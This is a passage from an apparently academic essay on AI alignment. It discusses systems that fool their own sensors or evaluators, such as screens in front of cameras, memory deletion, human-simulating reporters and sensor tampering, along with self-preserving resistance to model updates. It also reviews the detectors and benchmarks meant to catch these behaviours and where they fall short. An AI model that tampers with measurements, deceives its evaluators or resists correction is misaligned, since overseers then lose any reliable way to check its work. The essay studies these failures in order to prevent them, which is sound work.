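The other limit is that the agent may have no reason to keep looking. If 0.99 were changed to 1 in the first example, an agent that had learned the rules could predict $y$ forever after looking at two steps in a row. Blinding itself would then neither help nor hurt its objective, so it would be indifferent. Indifference is a weak safeguard, because even a small advantage, such as saving a little electricity, could lead the agent to blind itself. Real environments are rarely that predictable.

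### "Observations are all a system ever has"

Hibbard's utility, written out in full, is still a function of the agent's history. A critic could say that it is only a more elaborate way to score inputs, since inputs are the only information any system has.

The premise is nearly true, apart from the system's record of its own actions, but it doesn't show that an objective must be about inputs. Take a world-based objective $u(s)$, a plan $\pi$ and a fixed model that gives every probability. The law of total expectation says that

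$$E[u(s) \mid \pi] = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, E[u(s) \mid h].$$

The left side is the plan's expected score under the world-based objective. The right side is its expected score under $\tilde u(h) = E[u(s) \mid h]$, which depends only on the history. The two sides are equal for every plan, so both objectives rank plans the same way and lead to the same choices. This equality depends on the history including the system's actions. Otherwise, the same record could support different conclusions about the world under different plans.

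Suppose the apricot system can choose between two plans. If it fetches an apricot, one ends up on the plate with probability 0.90, and the camera then shows it. If it puts a screen with a picture of an apricot in front of the lens, the camera produces the right frame with probability 0.99, but the probability of an apricot on the plate is only 0.02, in case somebody else brings one.

| Plan | Frame shows | Probability | Score for the image | $E[u(s) \mid h]$ |
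|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | an apricot | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Fetch | no apricot | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen | an apricot | 0.99 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Screen | no apricot | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |

An objective over the image scores the screen at 0.99 and fetching at 0.90, so the system uses the screen. The converted objective, which uses the same history, scores the screen at $0.99 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.02$ and fetching at 0.90, so the system fetches.

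Changing how the frame alone is scored would not help. Suppose a frame with an apricot scores $p$ and a frame without one scores $q$. The screen's expected score then exceeds fetching's by $0.99p + 0.01q - (0.90p + 0.10q) = 0.09(p - q)$, so the system prefers the screen whenever the designer scores the apricot image above the empty plate. If the designer reverses the scores, the system prefers an empty plate to either plan. The improvement comes from including the actions and using a model of what they cause, not from any additional access to the world.

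Actions can change what an observation means even when nobody is being deceived. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent in a row of four cells, with a star in the third. The other three look alike, the agent is equally likely to start in any of them, and one move in ten goes the wrong way. If the agent moves east and sees no star, the chance that it is in the easternmost cell is 45%. If it moves west and sees no star, the same arithmetic gives 5%, even though the observation is the same.

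Kaelbling and colleagues also address the worry that such an agent is rewarded "for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that if the model is correct, the agent's beliefs are the true probabilities given its history, so the reward averaged over those beliefs is its true expected reward.

The two objectives are equivalent for choosing between plans, but they can score a particular outcome differently. If a courier delivers 97% of parcels, a world-based objective scores 1 when the parcel reaches the customer and 0 when it ends up in the river. The converted objective scores 0.97 in both cases, because the system never observes which one happened. Under either objective, the system would still choose this courier over one who delivers 90%.

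If the two objectives lead to the same choices, the main reason to use states is convenience. *Generalized Object Search* (2023) observes that a robot experiences only a sequence of actions and observations, but that a goal is awkward to specify in those terms. If the goal is a clean room, it is natural to specify that no dirty spot remains, including spots the robot can't see. With two actions and two observations per step, there are over a trillion possible histories of twenty steps, and the converted function needs a value for each. A designer can instead write "1 if there is an apricot on the plate" in one line and leave the rest to the model.

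A function of histories must also assign a value to histories that stop early. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 at each step, while another gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Each step counts half as much as the one before. On the usual assumption that an agent gets no reward after the end, the safe action is worth 1 in total and the risky one 2/3. That assumption would be wrong for an objective about apricots, because an apricot stays on the plate after someone switches the system off. When the converted function evaluates a history that stops there, it has to include the value of what probably happens afterwards.

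### Observation-utility agents

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski uses Daniel Dewey's term *observation-utility agent* for an agent that evaluates possible futures with its current utility function, much as in Schmidhuber's remedy.

Demski describes an agent meant to build bridges. A classifier learns from labelled examples to recognise successful bridge-building in the agent's observations, and the agent plans to satisfy the classifier. The agent therefore has a reason to play a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera, though it has no reason to tamper with the classifier. The designers can add examples of television screens labelled "not a bridge", but they can't foresee every trick, particularly if the agent keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

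Demski then considers giving the classifier the state of a learned world model instead of the observations. The agent trains its model only to predict well, and the classifier separately learns which states of the model count as having built a bridge. If the agent thinks of a trick that no training example covered, the classifier can reject it because the plan doesn't include building a bridge. This extends Hibbard's idea by replacing his written description with labelled examples. Demski thinks the approach still has serious problems, because the classifier may learn something other than bridges from the examples.

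The converted objective $\tilde u(h)$ makes his diagnosis more precise. An agent that maximises $\tilde u$ judges futures by applying a fixed function to their histories, so it is an observation-utility agent in the wide sense, but it still fetches the apricot. The agent with the video goes wrong because its classifier ignores what produced the images.

### When the model is wrong

Kaelbling and colleagues' result requires a correct model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) plays down this requirement, arguing that agents with bad models will have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, he says that if he mistook the pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

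An agent that plans searches for whatever its model rates highly, and some of those ratings will be wrong. Suppose the model mistakenly gives 1% of plans a nearly perfect score. An agent that considers one plan has a 1% chance of meeting such an error. If it considers a hundred plans and the errors are independent, the chance of meeting at least one rises to 63%, and when it does, it will probably choose an overrated plan. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. According to *RENEW* (2026), which is about repairing such errors with human preferences, a policy can exploit misjudged transitions to get high returns in the model that don't carry over to the real environment.

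*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives an exact definition. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in the true environment and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ its value according to the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi),$$

so that the model prefers the policy that is really worse. If policies may change over time, every model whose ranking differs from the true one is exploitable, leaving aside cases where all policies are equally good. Restricting the agent to policies that stay the same over time doesn't help much, since exploitation remains essentially unavoidable as long as the set of policies is large. The proofs cover environments with finitely many states that the agent can observe, which is an easier setting than the apricot system's.

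This is a serious limit on what a model-based objective can guarantee, but the definition of exploitability is strict. A model counts as exploitable even if the only two policies it ranks in the wrong order are both bad and nearly equal. The same work therefore derives a weaker guarantee, which tolerates errors up to a chosen size and holds if the agent doesn't plan too far ahead.

In practice the errors can be small. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that simulates futures in the latent space of a learned model. On one task, swinging up a two-jointed simulated arm, its predicted returns were close to its actual returns over three training runs with ten test episodes each. This is probably because it plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step, so it can correct mistakes before they add up. One simulated task is weak evidence, but the explanation fits the theory. It also suggests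 that errors could be a bigger problem for the objectives people care about most, because a patient's recovery or a lasting repair may need much longer plans.

### When the model changes

Everitt and colleagues turn Hibbard's proposal into *belief-based rewards*. Their agent keeps a belief state that summarises its history. This state may be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The reward function reads the belief state instead of the raw observations, which matter only because they inform the agent's beliefs about the world.

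They apply this to the grid world in which the agent can fill its own view with fake diamonds. If the agent adds a fifth fake, all the fakes disappear and its view clears. The model is trained only to predict observations, but to predict what the agent will see then, it has to keep track of the real diamonds. If the fakes were permanent and the real diamonds never affected anything the agent later observed, training would not push the model to represent them. A belief-based reward can therefore only be about things that sometimes affect observations.

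The reward function also has to read the model's beliefs correctly, and their format can change. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as $(0.9, 0.1)$, while a retrained model might represent it as $(0.1, 0.9)$. If the apricot system's reward is the first number, retraining cuts its reward from 0.9 to 0.1 although the apricot hasn't moved, and the system will then try to keep the plate empty.

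An agent that foresees this may try to keep its present model, and so resist learning that would correct its mistakes. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. The designer can update the reward function whenever the model changes, so that it still reads the agent's beliefs correctly. Or the agent can plan as though it would always use its present model, which gives it no reason to interfere with later ones. The second approach assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. It also removes only the incentive to interfere, so someone still has to make sure that the reward function can read the new model. Demski suggests relearning the classifier from the original labelled examples each time the model changes.

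A reward computed from the system's beliefs can differ from the converted objective even when the model is perfect. Everitt and colleagues point out that a designer can encourage checking by giving reward only when the task is clearly complete. Suppose the system gets 1 if its final confidence in the apricot is at least 0.95, and 0 otherwise. One plan leaves an apricot on the plate with probability 0.94 but allows no check, so the system's confidence stays at 0.94 and it gets 0. Another succeeds with probability 0.80 and lets the camera confirm it, so the average reward is 0.80. The system chooses the second plan, although the first is more likely to produce an apricot. A designer might accept this in order to be able to check the result. But the reward now depends on whether the system is confident the apricot is there, and a reward based on beliefs is equivalent to $u(s)$ only if it averages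 $u(s)$ over those beliefs.

### When the system can change its own beliefs

"Maximise your confidence that there is an apricot" can mean two things. The system may ask how likely an apricot is, given everything it now expects to do, or it may ask how confident it will be later. For a system that keeps an honest record and updates correctly, the two agree on average. If $h'$ is the history after the next observation,

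$$E\big[P(z=1 \mid h') \mid h, a\big] = P(z=1 \mid h, a).$$

If the system fetches an apricot and then looks at the result, it expects a 90% chance of becoming certain that it succeeded and a 10% chance of becoming certain that it failed. Its average confidence after looking is therefore 0.90, the same as its forecast now, so it can't expect to raise its confidence just by looking.

The equation fails if the system can edit its memory. Suppose it puts the screen in front of the lens and then deletes its record of doing so. Later it sees an apricot in the frame and no sign of a trick, so it is, say, 97% confident that the fruit is there. Since this plan produces the right frame 99% of the time, the system's average later confidence is about 0.96, although it now gives the fruit only a 0.02 chance of being there. A system that maximises its later confidence will choose this plan, because 0.96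 is more than the 0.90 it would get from fetching the apricot. A system that judges the plan by its present model, which takes the deletion into account, gives it 0.02 and fetches the apricot instead.

A designer should therefore have the system score predicted states of the world, using the model it has when it plans, not the beliefs it will hold afterwards. Hibbard uses the same idea to explain why he doesn't become a drug addict. He predicts from his present model that addiction would change his motives, and he judges that future by what he cares about now, including his health and his wife.

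He also proves that such an agent won't replace its own utility function, assuming that the environment can't read or write the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The result also holds for utilities that aren't model-based, and it protects a badly chosen objective just as well as a good one. The first assumption is doubtful for a physical machine because, as *Embedded Agency* describes, an agent's parts can be modified like anything else in the world. For example, a power cut can erase part of a system's memory, and the system will then act on what is left even if it has no wish to deceive itself.

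A system can manipulate some objectives even if all its beliefs are accurate. If the latent variable is a customer's satisfaction, the system could persuade her to prefer an empty plate, and its model would correctly represent her as satisfied. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes evaluating outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. Tomorrow's plate is then judged by what she wants today, so the system gains nothing by changing her mind overnight. The drawback is that this method also ignores any change of mind she may have for good reasons.

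### Systems with no objective to define

Hibbard assumes that an engineer can write a utility function and connect it to a model, but many large systems have no place to put one. Training adjusts a single network until its behaviour scores well, and the same weights may determine both what it predicts and what it pursues. Demski himself suspects, in a discussion below his essay, that utility functions are the wrong concept. He would rather have a system learn what a person would want it to do in a given situation, though the system would then have to describe its situation in terms a person can understand.

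This is a strong objection to applying the two-step proposal to every kind of system. It is weaker for planners like the one in *Dream-MPC*, which predict future latent states and estimate the reward in each. An engineer could replace the reward estimator with a component that detects apricots. However, designers usually train the estimator to predict the reward signal, so an objective computed from latent variables can still be about the signal if the variable it relies on represents the button being pressed.

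Engineers could still train a network without separate parts on rewards computed from another system's world model. The network would then earn little reward from the screen whenever that model recognised it as a screen. This changes the training signal, but the network may still learn a different goal, like the agent that kept following its partner even when the partner led it to the wrong spheres.

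Engineers can ask which objective a network's behaviour fits even if nobody wrote one. They could let the network choose between fetching an apricot and using a screen that can show an image of one, and vary how hard the fetching is. If the network has shown that it understands what a screen does, and it consistently chooses the screen whenever that is the more reliable way to get the image, its behaviour fits an objective over images. Consistent fetching is harder to interpret, because the network may value apricots or may just have learned to avoid screens.

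## Misidentification

A model that predicts its inputs well needs latent variables for more than apricots. Suppose the observer now watches the plate on a monitor. An apricot reflects light into the camera, the camera produces an image, and the observer sees the image, believes an apricot is there, and presses the button. A good model may have a variable for every link in this chain. In ordinary training these variables change together, so an objective that rewards whatever correlates with success could end up rewarding any of them.

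It makes no difference which variable in the causal chain the objective refers to until something breaks the chain. If the objective refers to the apricots, the system fetches fruit. If it refers to the image of them, a photograph is enough, and if it refers to the observer's belief, the system can phone her and lie. The system's model may be accurate in all three cases, so model-based objectives, which protect against a system that fools itself, don't prevent this error. An objective can also refer to something too early in the chain, such as the grocer's delivery that morning.

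### Yudkowsky's toy problem

Arbital's entry on environmental goals includes a small exercise of this kind, with a commentary by the AI alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It has these variables:

- $E_{1,t}, \dots, E_{n,t}$ describe the environment at step $t$. The goal is $E_1$, which is 1 when an apricot is on the plate.
- $S_t$ is a complicated input that depends on the environment, like a camera image.
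- $R_t$ is the reward channel, which depends on the environment and on the system's action.
- $A_t$ is the action. Together with the present environment, it determines the next one.

The $E$s together make up the world state $s$, and $S$ and $R$ make up the observation $o$. At first the designers restrict the system's actions, for example by clipping its outputs to the range from 0 to 0.5. Within that range only $E_1, \dots, E_m$ ever change. The others stay at 0, and while they do, the reward is correct:

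$$E_{m+1,t} = \dots = E_{n,t} = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; R_t = E_{1,t}.$$

The designers later lift the restriction, so the system can change the remaining variables, one of which might be a robot hand on the button. Some values of these variables produce reward while $E_1$ is 0, and do so more easily than apricots. An ordinary reinforcement learner would presumably switch to the easier method. The exercise is to find a training method that keeps the system pursuing $E_1$.

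Two further conditions exclude solutions that work only in the toy problem. The system must get better at producing apricots as its range of action grows, so the designers can't just freeze its learning. Its actions must also be able to corrupt $S$, for example by putting a television in front of the camera. If some part of $S$ always matched $E_1$, a system that had only learned to pursue that part of its input would appear to have solved the problem.

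The entry describes two approaches. In *causal identification*, the designers use statistics to single out $E_1$ as one of the hidden causes of the data while the system is passive, then build an agent that keeps optimising that cause. In *learning to avoid tampering*, they widen the system's range in stages, each with a new and easier way to get $R$ without an apricot. During the early stages, an extra signal $Q$ indicates when the system got $R$ by a fake route. The designers then switch $Q$ off and test whether the system also avoids fakes it has not encountered. At some point the system must become able to interfere with $Q$ as well, because otherwise the exercise assumes an incorruptible signal.

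Yudkowsky thought the tampering approach was closer to something engineers could try, but he suspected that it would only train a system not to interfere with its own inputs. If a stranger held the button down, such a system may collect its reward without fetching an apricot, since it did not tamper with anything itself. A system that has identified $E_1$ would still have a reason to fetch one. He allowed that, with luck, a system might learn to identify causes as its way of avoiding tampering.

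### What the labellers labelled

The obvious way to identify a cause is to label examples of it, as in Demski's proposal for the bridge-building agent. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, he points out that even a classifier that takes the state of a learned world model as input can learn a different concept from the intended one. Let $B(x)$ mean that somebody builds a bridge in situation $x$. Let $L(x)$ mean that $x$ is one of the situations recorded for training this system and a person labelled it as bridge-building.

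$L$ matches every label by definition, while $B$ matches all but the mistaken ones, so $B$ can never fit the labels better than $L$. If the only mistakes in a thousand labels were four piers labelled as bridges, $B$ would match 996 labels and $L$ would match all thousand. With perfect labellers, both match every label.

Negative examples don't help distinguish $B$ from $L$. If the designers label a television screen "not a bridge", $B$ gives the right answer, and so does $L$, since nobody labelled the screen as a bridge. To rule out $L$, the designers would need a situation whose label differed from the label they gave it, which is impossible.

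It is less clear what a system with objective $L$ would do. If $L$ is read strictly, no future bridge would count, because it isn't in the training record, so the system might try to tamper with the record. A looser version of $L$, "whatever would make a person label it a bridge", has a more familiar problem. A commenter on Demski's essay imagines a system that creates stimuli that would hack the labeller's brain, even if the labeller is no longer alive to see them.

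Another commenter asked whether this is just overfitting, as when a system trained in a green room learns that playing the piano means playing it in a green room. The problems are similar, but designers can collect examples in a blue room, whereas they can't collect a labelled example that nobody has labelled. Training also tends to favour some hypotheses over others that fit equally well, and $L$ is available only to a system whose model includes labellers and a training record. A small bridge classifier probably has no such concept, while a system that understands its own training does. Demski's argument therefore proves that labels can't exclude $L$, but leaves open how often a system would learn it.

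His proposed remedy is to ask people about made-up cases. Suppose robots span a canyon on a planet without people, and nobody records anything. People who hear the story say that the robots built a bridge. This rules out the hypothesis "somebody in the situation labels it a bridge", which gives the wrong answer. But the people who answered have now labelled the story. The hypothesis "what people say when we describe a case to them" fits the invented cases as perfectly as $L$ fitted the real ones, so the invented cases can't rule it out.

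Demski's fuller suggestion, that people judge the system's hypotheses as well as cases, is more promising. People can reject the hypothesis "success means whatever you call success", and the designers can write the learning rule so that it drops rejected hypotheses however well they fit. But the system would have to explain its learned concepts in terms that people understand, which Demski regards as a large problem of its own.

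### Flies and retinal patterns

Philosophers have a similar puzzle about animals. When a fly passes a frog, a state in the frog's visual system makes the frog snap. People naturally say that the state is about the fly, but the fly causes it by way of a pattern on the retina. The *distality problem* is to explain why the state isn't about that pattern instead. Justin Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* illustrates the problem with a snake and a snake-shaped impression on the retina.

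Statistics alone seem to give the wrong answer. Suppose a fly produces the right retinal pattern 95 times in 100, and the pattern triggers the state 99 times in 100. Then the state occurs 99% of the time when the pattern is present, and about 94% of the time when a fly is. The pattern, which is the nearer cause, fits better than the fly, just as $L$ fits better than $B$. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, list mistakes about distance as one of four difficulties for theories that rely only on information.

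Teleological theories add the idea of a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, they try to explain how mental states can be about things. Fred Dretske suggested in 1986 that an animal with several ways of detecting the same object has a state about the object. If sight and smell of food both produce the same inner state, that state correlates better with food than with any one sensory pattern. A possible objection is that the state also correlates with "the sight pattern or the smell pattern". Dretske answered that an animal that learns can keep adding ways to detect food, so no fixed list of patterns covers them all, whereas the food stays the same.

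According to Collier's summary in *Seeing Past Causes*, Karen Neander held that a simple sensory state is about $F$ if and only if it has the function of being caused by $F$. She ruled out the retinal pattern as what the frog's state is about by arguing that the frog's visual system responds to the pattern as a means of responding to the fly, and not the other way round. Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, looks for the correlation that directly explains how the animal succeeds at its task. The state's correlation with the retinal pattern helps explain why the frog catches the fly only because the pattern correlates with flies, so the state is about the fly.

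Peter Schulte's answer uses perceptual constancy, the ability to respond in the same way to one object across very different inputs. An apricot 60 centimetres away casts an image half as wide as it does at 30, yet it looks about the same size. Schulte proposed that a perceptual state is about an outer object only if a constancy mechanism produced it and two other conditions are met. Garson objects that this is essentially Dretske's idea with an added restriction, and that Schulte gives no argument for the restriction. He also objects that one of the other conditions, a requirement of "naturalness" meant to exclude disjunctions, is ad hoc. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms do not apply to his view and that Garson's Dretskean alternative has empirical problems.

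Even when it is settled that a state refers to an external object rather than to sensory input, it may not be settled which description of the object is the right one. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* discusses whether the frog's state is about small black dots or about food, a question Jerry Fodor raised in 1990. A similar question is whether a trained system pursues apricots or small orange fruit.

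These theories concern what a state is about. A designer also has to consider which state the objective uses, because a model can have clear variables for both the apricot and the observer's belief while its objective uses the belief instead of the apricot.

Training also differs from evolution in what it favours. Evolution favoured responses to real flies, because a frog that swallowed pellets would starve however much they looked like flies. In the apricot case, training strengthens whatever produced the signal, and fetching apricots is a means of producing that signal. Neander's order of means and ends therefore seems to pick out the button press. A designer could appeal instead to the purpose people built the system for, much as a thermometer's function comes from its maker. That purpose would determine what the system is supposed to pursue, but a badly trained system might still pursue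 something else.

### What varied inputs and interventions rule out

Constancy does suggest that engineers can vary the inputs while keeping the apricot the same. They can also deliberately break each link of the chain. Suppose they inspect the plate by hand after every run, record success or failure, and train the system on that record rather than on the button.

| Added training runs | Record | Candidate excluded |
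|---|---|---|
| Apricots under many lamps, from many angles and through several cameras | success | one particular pattern of pixels |
| An engineer presses the button over an empty plate | failure | the button press |
| An apricot is on the plate while the observer is asleep | success | the observer's belief |
| In view of the camera, an engineer puts up a screen that shows an apricot; the plate is empty | failure | any image of an apricot |
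| A wax apricot is on the plate until the arm cuts it open | failure | anything that looks like an apricot |
| People judge invented cases in which nobody keeps a record | success if the fruit is there | a success recorded within the case |

Varying the inputs, the counterpart of constancy, removes only the least plausible candidate. The interventions rule out more, and one clear run of each can be enough. But they work only if the system can find out what happened, for example by seeing the screen go up.

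No training run rules out "what the engineers say about the run", for the reason Demski gives. There are also many candidates that are more contrived, such as "an image of an apricot, unless it comes from a screen of the kind used in training". The engineers can test any one of these but not all of them, so they have to rely on the network learning the simpler concept. Schulte's naturalness condition would play a similar role here. The condition may be ad hoc in a theory of content, but in training it becomes an empirical question about which concepts networks learn easily.

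Designers can avoid misidentification if they build the world themselves. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, trains networks in a small simulated world where thirsty people ask for water, some of it poisoned. Balogh defines harm by what happens to the person, not by any report of it, and a witness or sensor only reveals the person's state. Networks with the full set of protections caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. But the designer specified the world's states in advance, so "the person's state" already had a definite meaning. In a model learned from camera images, someone would first have to find what represents that state.

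### Asking the system what it knows

Perhaps designers could ask the system whether the apricot is there instead of looking for the right variable themselves. ARC's 2021 report, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, calls the problem of getting a truthful answer *eliciting latent knowledge*. Its example is the SmartVault, a building full of machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. A predictor takes a camera's view and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people, and may find some that put a picture in front of the camera.

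To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow take the picture into account. The proposal is to train an additional component, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it still answers truthfully when they are not.

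Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and reports whether it lies in the vault or in a robber's bag. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. The two give the same answers, and so score equally, wherever people judge correctly. Where people make mistakes in training, the simulator scores better. If the SmartVault relies on the simulator's answers, it again has a reason to choose plans that deceive people.

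ARC did not want to depend on extra sensors instead, because they might fail against a capable enough planner. People would also have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the worry into theorems. One of their examples is a system that reads weather reports with temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining, which the developers can't observe. Its answer $y$ is *honest* if $y$ is the most probable value by its own lights:

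$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_A(Y = y' \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible answer } y',$$

where $P_A$ stands for the system's own beliefs. The evaluator, however, rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's best guess.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system will simulate the evaluator. In the apricot case, suppose that 3% of training runs contain wax fruit and the evaluator always takes it for real. An honest system that recognises wax loses 3% of its reward, so it isn't optimal. They also prove that perfect evaluation in training doesn't rule out a simulator. If the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside training, a method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable systems may still produce one.

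The result shows what may happen, without giving a probability. It also doesn't cover methods that distinguish between the kinds of reporter, for example by examining the network's internal workings or by favouring one kind. And the proofs assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it would be in practice. They do show that good feedback on a system's answers can't by itself guarantee honesty.

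*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality, tells it how good each one is, and then asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model might learn how answers change as evaluation improves and extend that trend to the ideal case. But an ideal evaluator is outside the training range, and a model that learned to answer as if for the best evaluator seen in training would fit the same data.

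Researchers can also look for truth inside the network by training a *probe*, a simple classifier, on its internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. Such probes often work, but *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that its own probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than what the model believes. Most true statements are also likely, so a probe can track the wrong variable, just as an objective can.

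### Sensor readings with unusual causes

Christiano's follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, starts from cases where the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault. Researchers look for the explanation of that appearance in the model's computation, then check whether the same explanation holds in each new case. This doesn't require the system to answer in human terms. Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same, but no longer for the normal reason, which was that light kept reflecting off one stable arrangement of atoms.

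Another of its examples uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. One pattern, the glider, travels diagonally. Sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75) report whether their cells are alive, and throughout training the second sensor responds exactly 200 steps after the first because a glider has travelled between them. Two separate gliders could produce the same readings by hitting the sensors at the right times. The task is to use the model's computation to tell these cases apart, without any labelled examples of the coincidence.

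The idea resembles disjunctivism, since it treats two cases that look the same as different in kind. It also describes the bad case only negatively, much as Martin does with hallucination. An anomalous reading is one that the normal explanation doesn't cover. This is attractive in practice because nobody has to list the possible tricks in advance.

The resemblance is limited because a detector that reads a network's computation works only if that computation differs between genuine and faked observations. It can't detect a recording that somebody secretly plays into the camera cable. It is more likely to detect tampering that the system itself plans, because the predictor receives the plan as input.

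It is also unclear what counts as the same reason. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* notes that researchers have no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one may be most of the problem. Unusual reasons can also be innocent. If the apricot system puts its apricot under a glass cover for the first time, the image arises in a slightly new way. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes an error in measuring a variable from a change in the process that produces it. Later effects follow the new value only if the process has changed. For example, a scale under the plate would register the covered apricot but not an apricot shown on a screen.

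### Tests on trained models

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing detection methods. Each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The measurements are always correct in the trusted part of each dataset, but in the untrusted part they sometimes all indicate success when the outcome didn't occur. These examples are called *fake positives*. One dataset consists of short Python programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements check the shine, hardness and printed name of the vault's contents. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while altered code reports the diamond's shine and name.

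A detector has to rank real successes above fake ones without labels showing which successes in the untrusted data are real. Its score, the AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5. One method that did well looked for examples where the measurements disagreed, treated the disagreement as a sign of failed tampering, and trained a probe to recognise such examples. It scored 0.95 on the vault and 0.86 on a set of stories about an AI with a profit target. On the set closest to everyday practice, where the task is to tell whether a function that passes its tests is correct, no method improved much on simple baselines.

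A commenter on the forum post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* objected that for most important tasks, nobody can construct robust, redundant measurements. The method also depends on tampering sometimes failing, but a careful system might leave no failed attempts behind.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, address the second of these weaknesses. They train two classifiers that must agree with all the trusted data but disagree confidently on some of the untrusted examples. This can separate two concepts that always occurred together in training. On the vault, ACE came within 0.01 of the older method without using any untrusted measurements. (In their rerun, the older method's scores differed from the original ones, at 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories, perhaps because the starting models differed.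 They advise against comparing the two sets of results directly.) ACE is close to what a designer facing the table of candidates would want, because it finds cases on which the candidates differ, and people can then label a few of them. However, it needs an estimate of how often the concepts disagree, and the classifiers can learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

Anomaly detectors have had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like "Bob". The detectors had to notice the faulty rule after seeing only easy, correct examples. With access to unlabelled test data, the best detector had an average score of 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On non-arithmetic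 tasks with Llama, average scores were below 0.8 and often near chance. The original version of the task used only two names, so detectors could do well by responding to the name instead of the reasoning. When Johnston and colleagues used many names, detection became harder on most tasks.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a network's weights and record how its error on a new input changes. If that error moves together with the error on trusted inputs, the network is probably handling both in the same way. The method doesn't rely on reading the network's internal activity, which an attacker can disguise. They tested it mainly on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. In language models it consistently scored above 0.98, even on models trained to hide the trigger from other detectors.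 Backdoors are probably easier to detect than sensor tampering, because a backdoor is a separate mechanism added to a network that otherwise works normally. A system that plans its own tampering may use the same mechanism for the photograph as for the apricot.

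## What "the world itself" can mean for a learned model

Engineers who inspect the plate by hand assume that an apricot is either there or not, and that something in the system's model could represent this fact. They are surely right about apricots, but people also care about things whose place in the world is less clear. Suppose a man wants his grandmother's ghost to be happy. He doesn't just want to believe that she is happy, so a system that staged a séance to convince him would have failed. Yet there are no ghosts, so it is unclear what would count as success.

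John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, introduces the *pointers problem* with the example of the happiness of ghosts. People's values depend on latent variables in their models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's moods. People care about the actual state of these things, whatever anyone estimates it to be. For example, someone can hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even though they may never find out. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, such a variable corresponds to in the world or in another model.

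A system that is supposed to help the man could plan with his model, but it would then inherit his mistakes, including the ghosts. A more accurate model may have no variable for the thing he cares about. The system can't learn how much he values the happiness of people his choices can't affect by watching his behaviour, since those choices don't show it. Trees are an easier case because examining one tree gives information about the next, and even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice and use that pattern.

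Abram Demski accepts the problem but thinks that the right way to translate a person's values into another model depends on that person's own standards, not on a general rule for matching models. Suppose an assistant kept an ideal reasoner's utility function but replaced the reasoner's starting beliefs with its own. It could then make plans that the reasoner has good grounds to distrust, for example if it believed that the moon was made of blue cheese. The assistant loses nothing by using the reasoner's starting beliefs, because if they justify trusting its learned model, it will trust that model too. Real people's beliefs are too unreliable to use this literally, so Demski would rely on the standards that people endorse on reflection. People already have practice at translating their values when their beliefs change. A grandson who wants to please his grandmother's ghost, and then stops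 believing in ghosts, may decide that he cares about honouring her memory, or he may drop the wish.

Wentworth agrees that the best solution would include such standards, but he expects that a general way of matching models exists, as long as it can report an error in cases like the ghost. Demski's proposal handles the ghost better, but it requires the system to represent what a person would endorse on reflection. Someone would have to specify what that additional latent variable corresponds to.

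### Latent variables that data cannot tell apart

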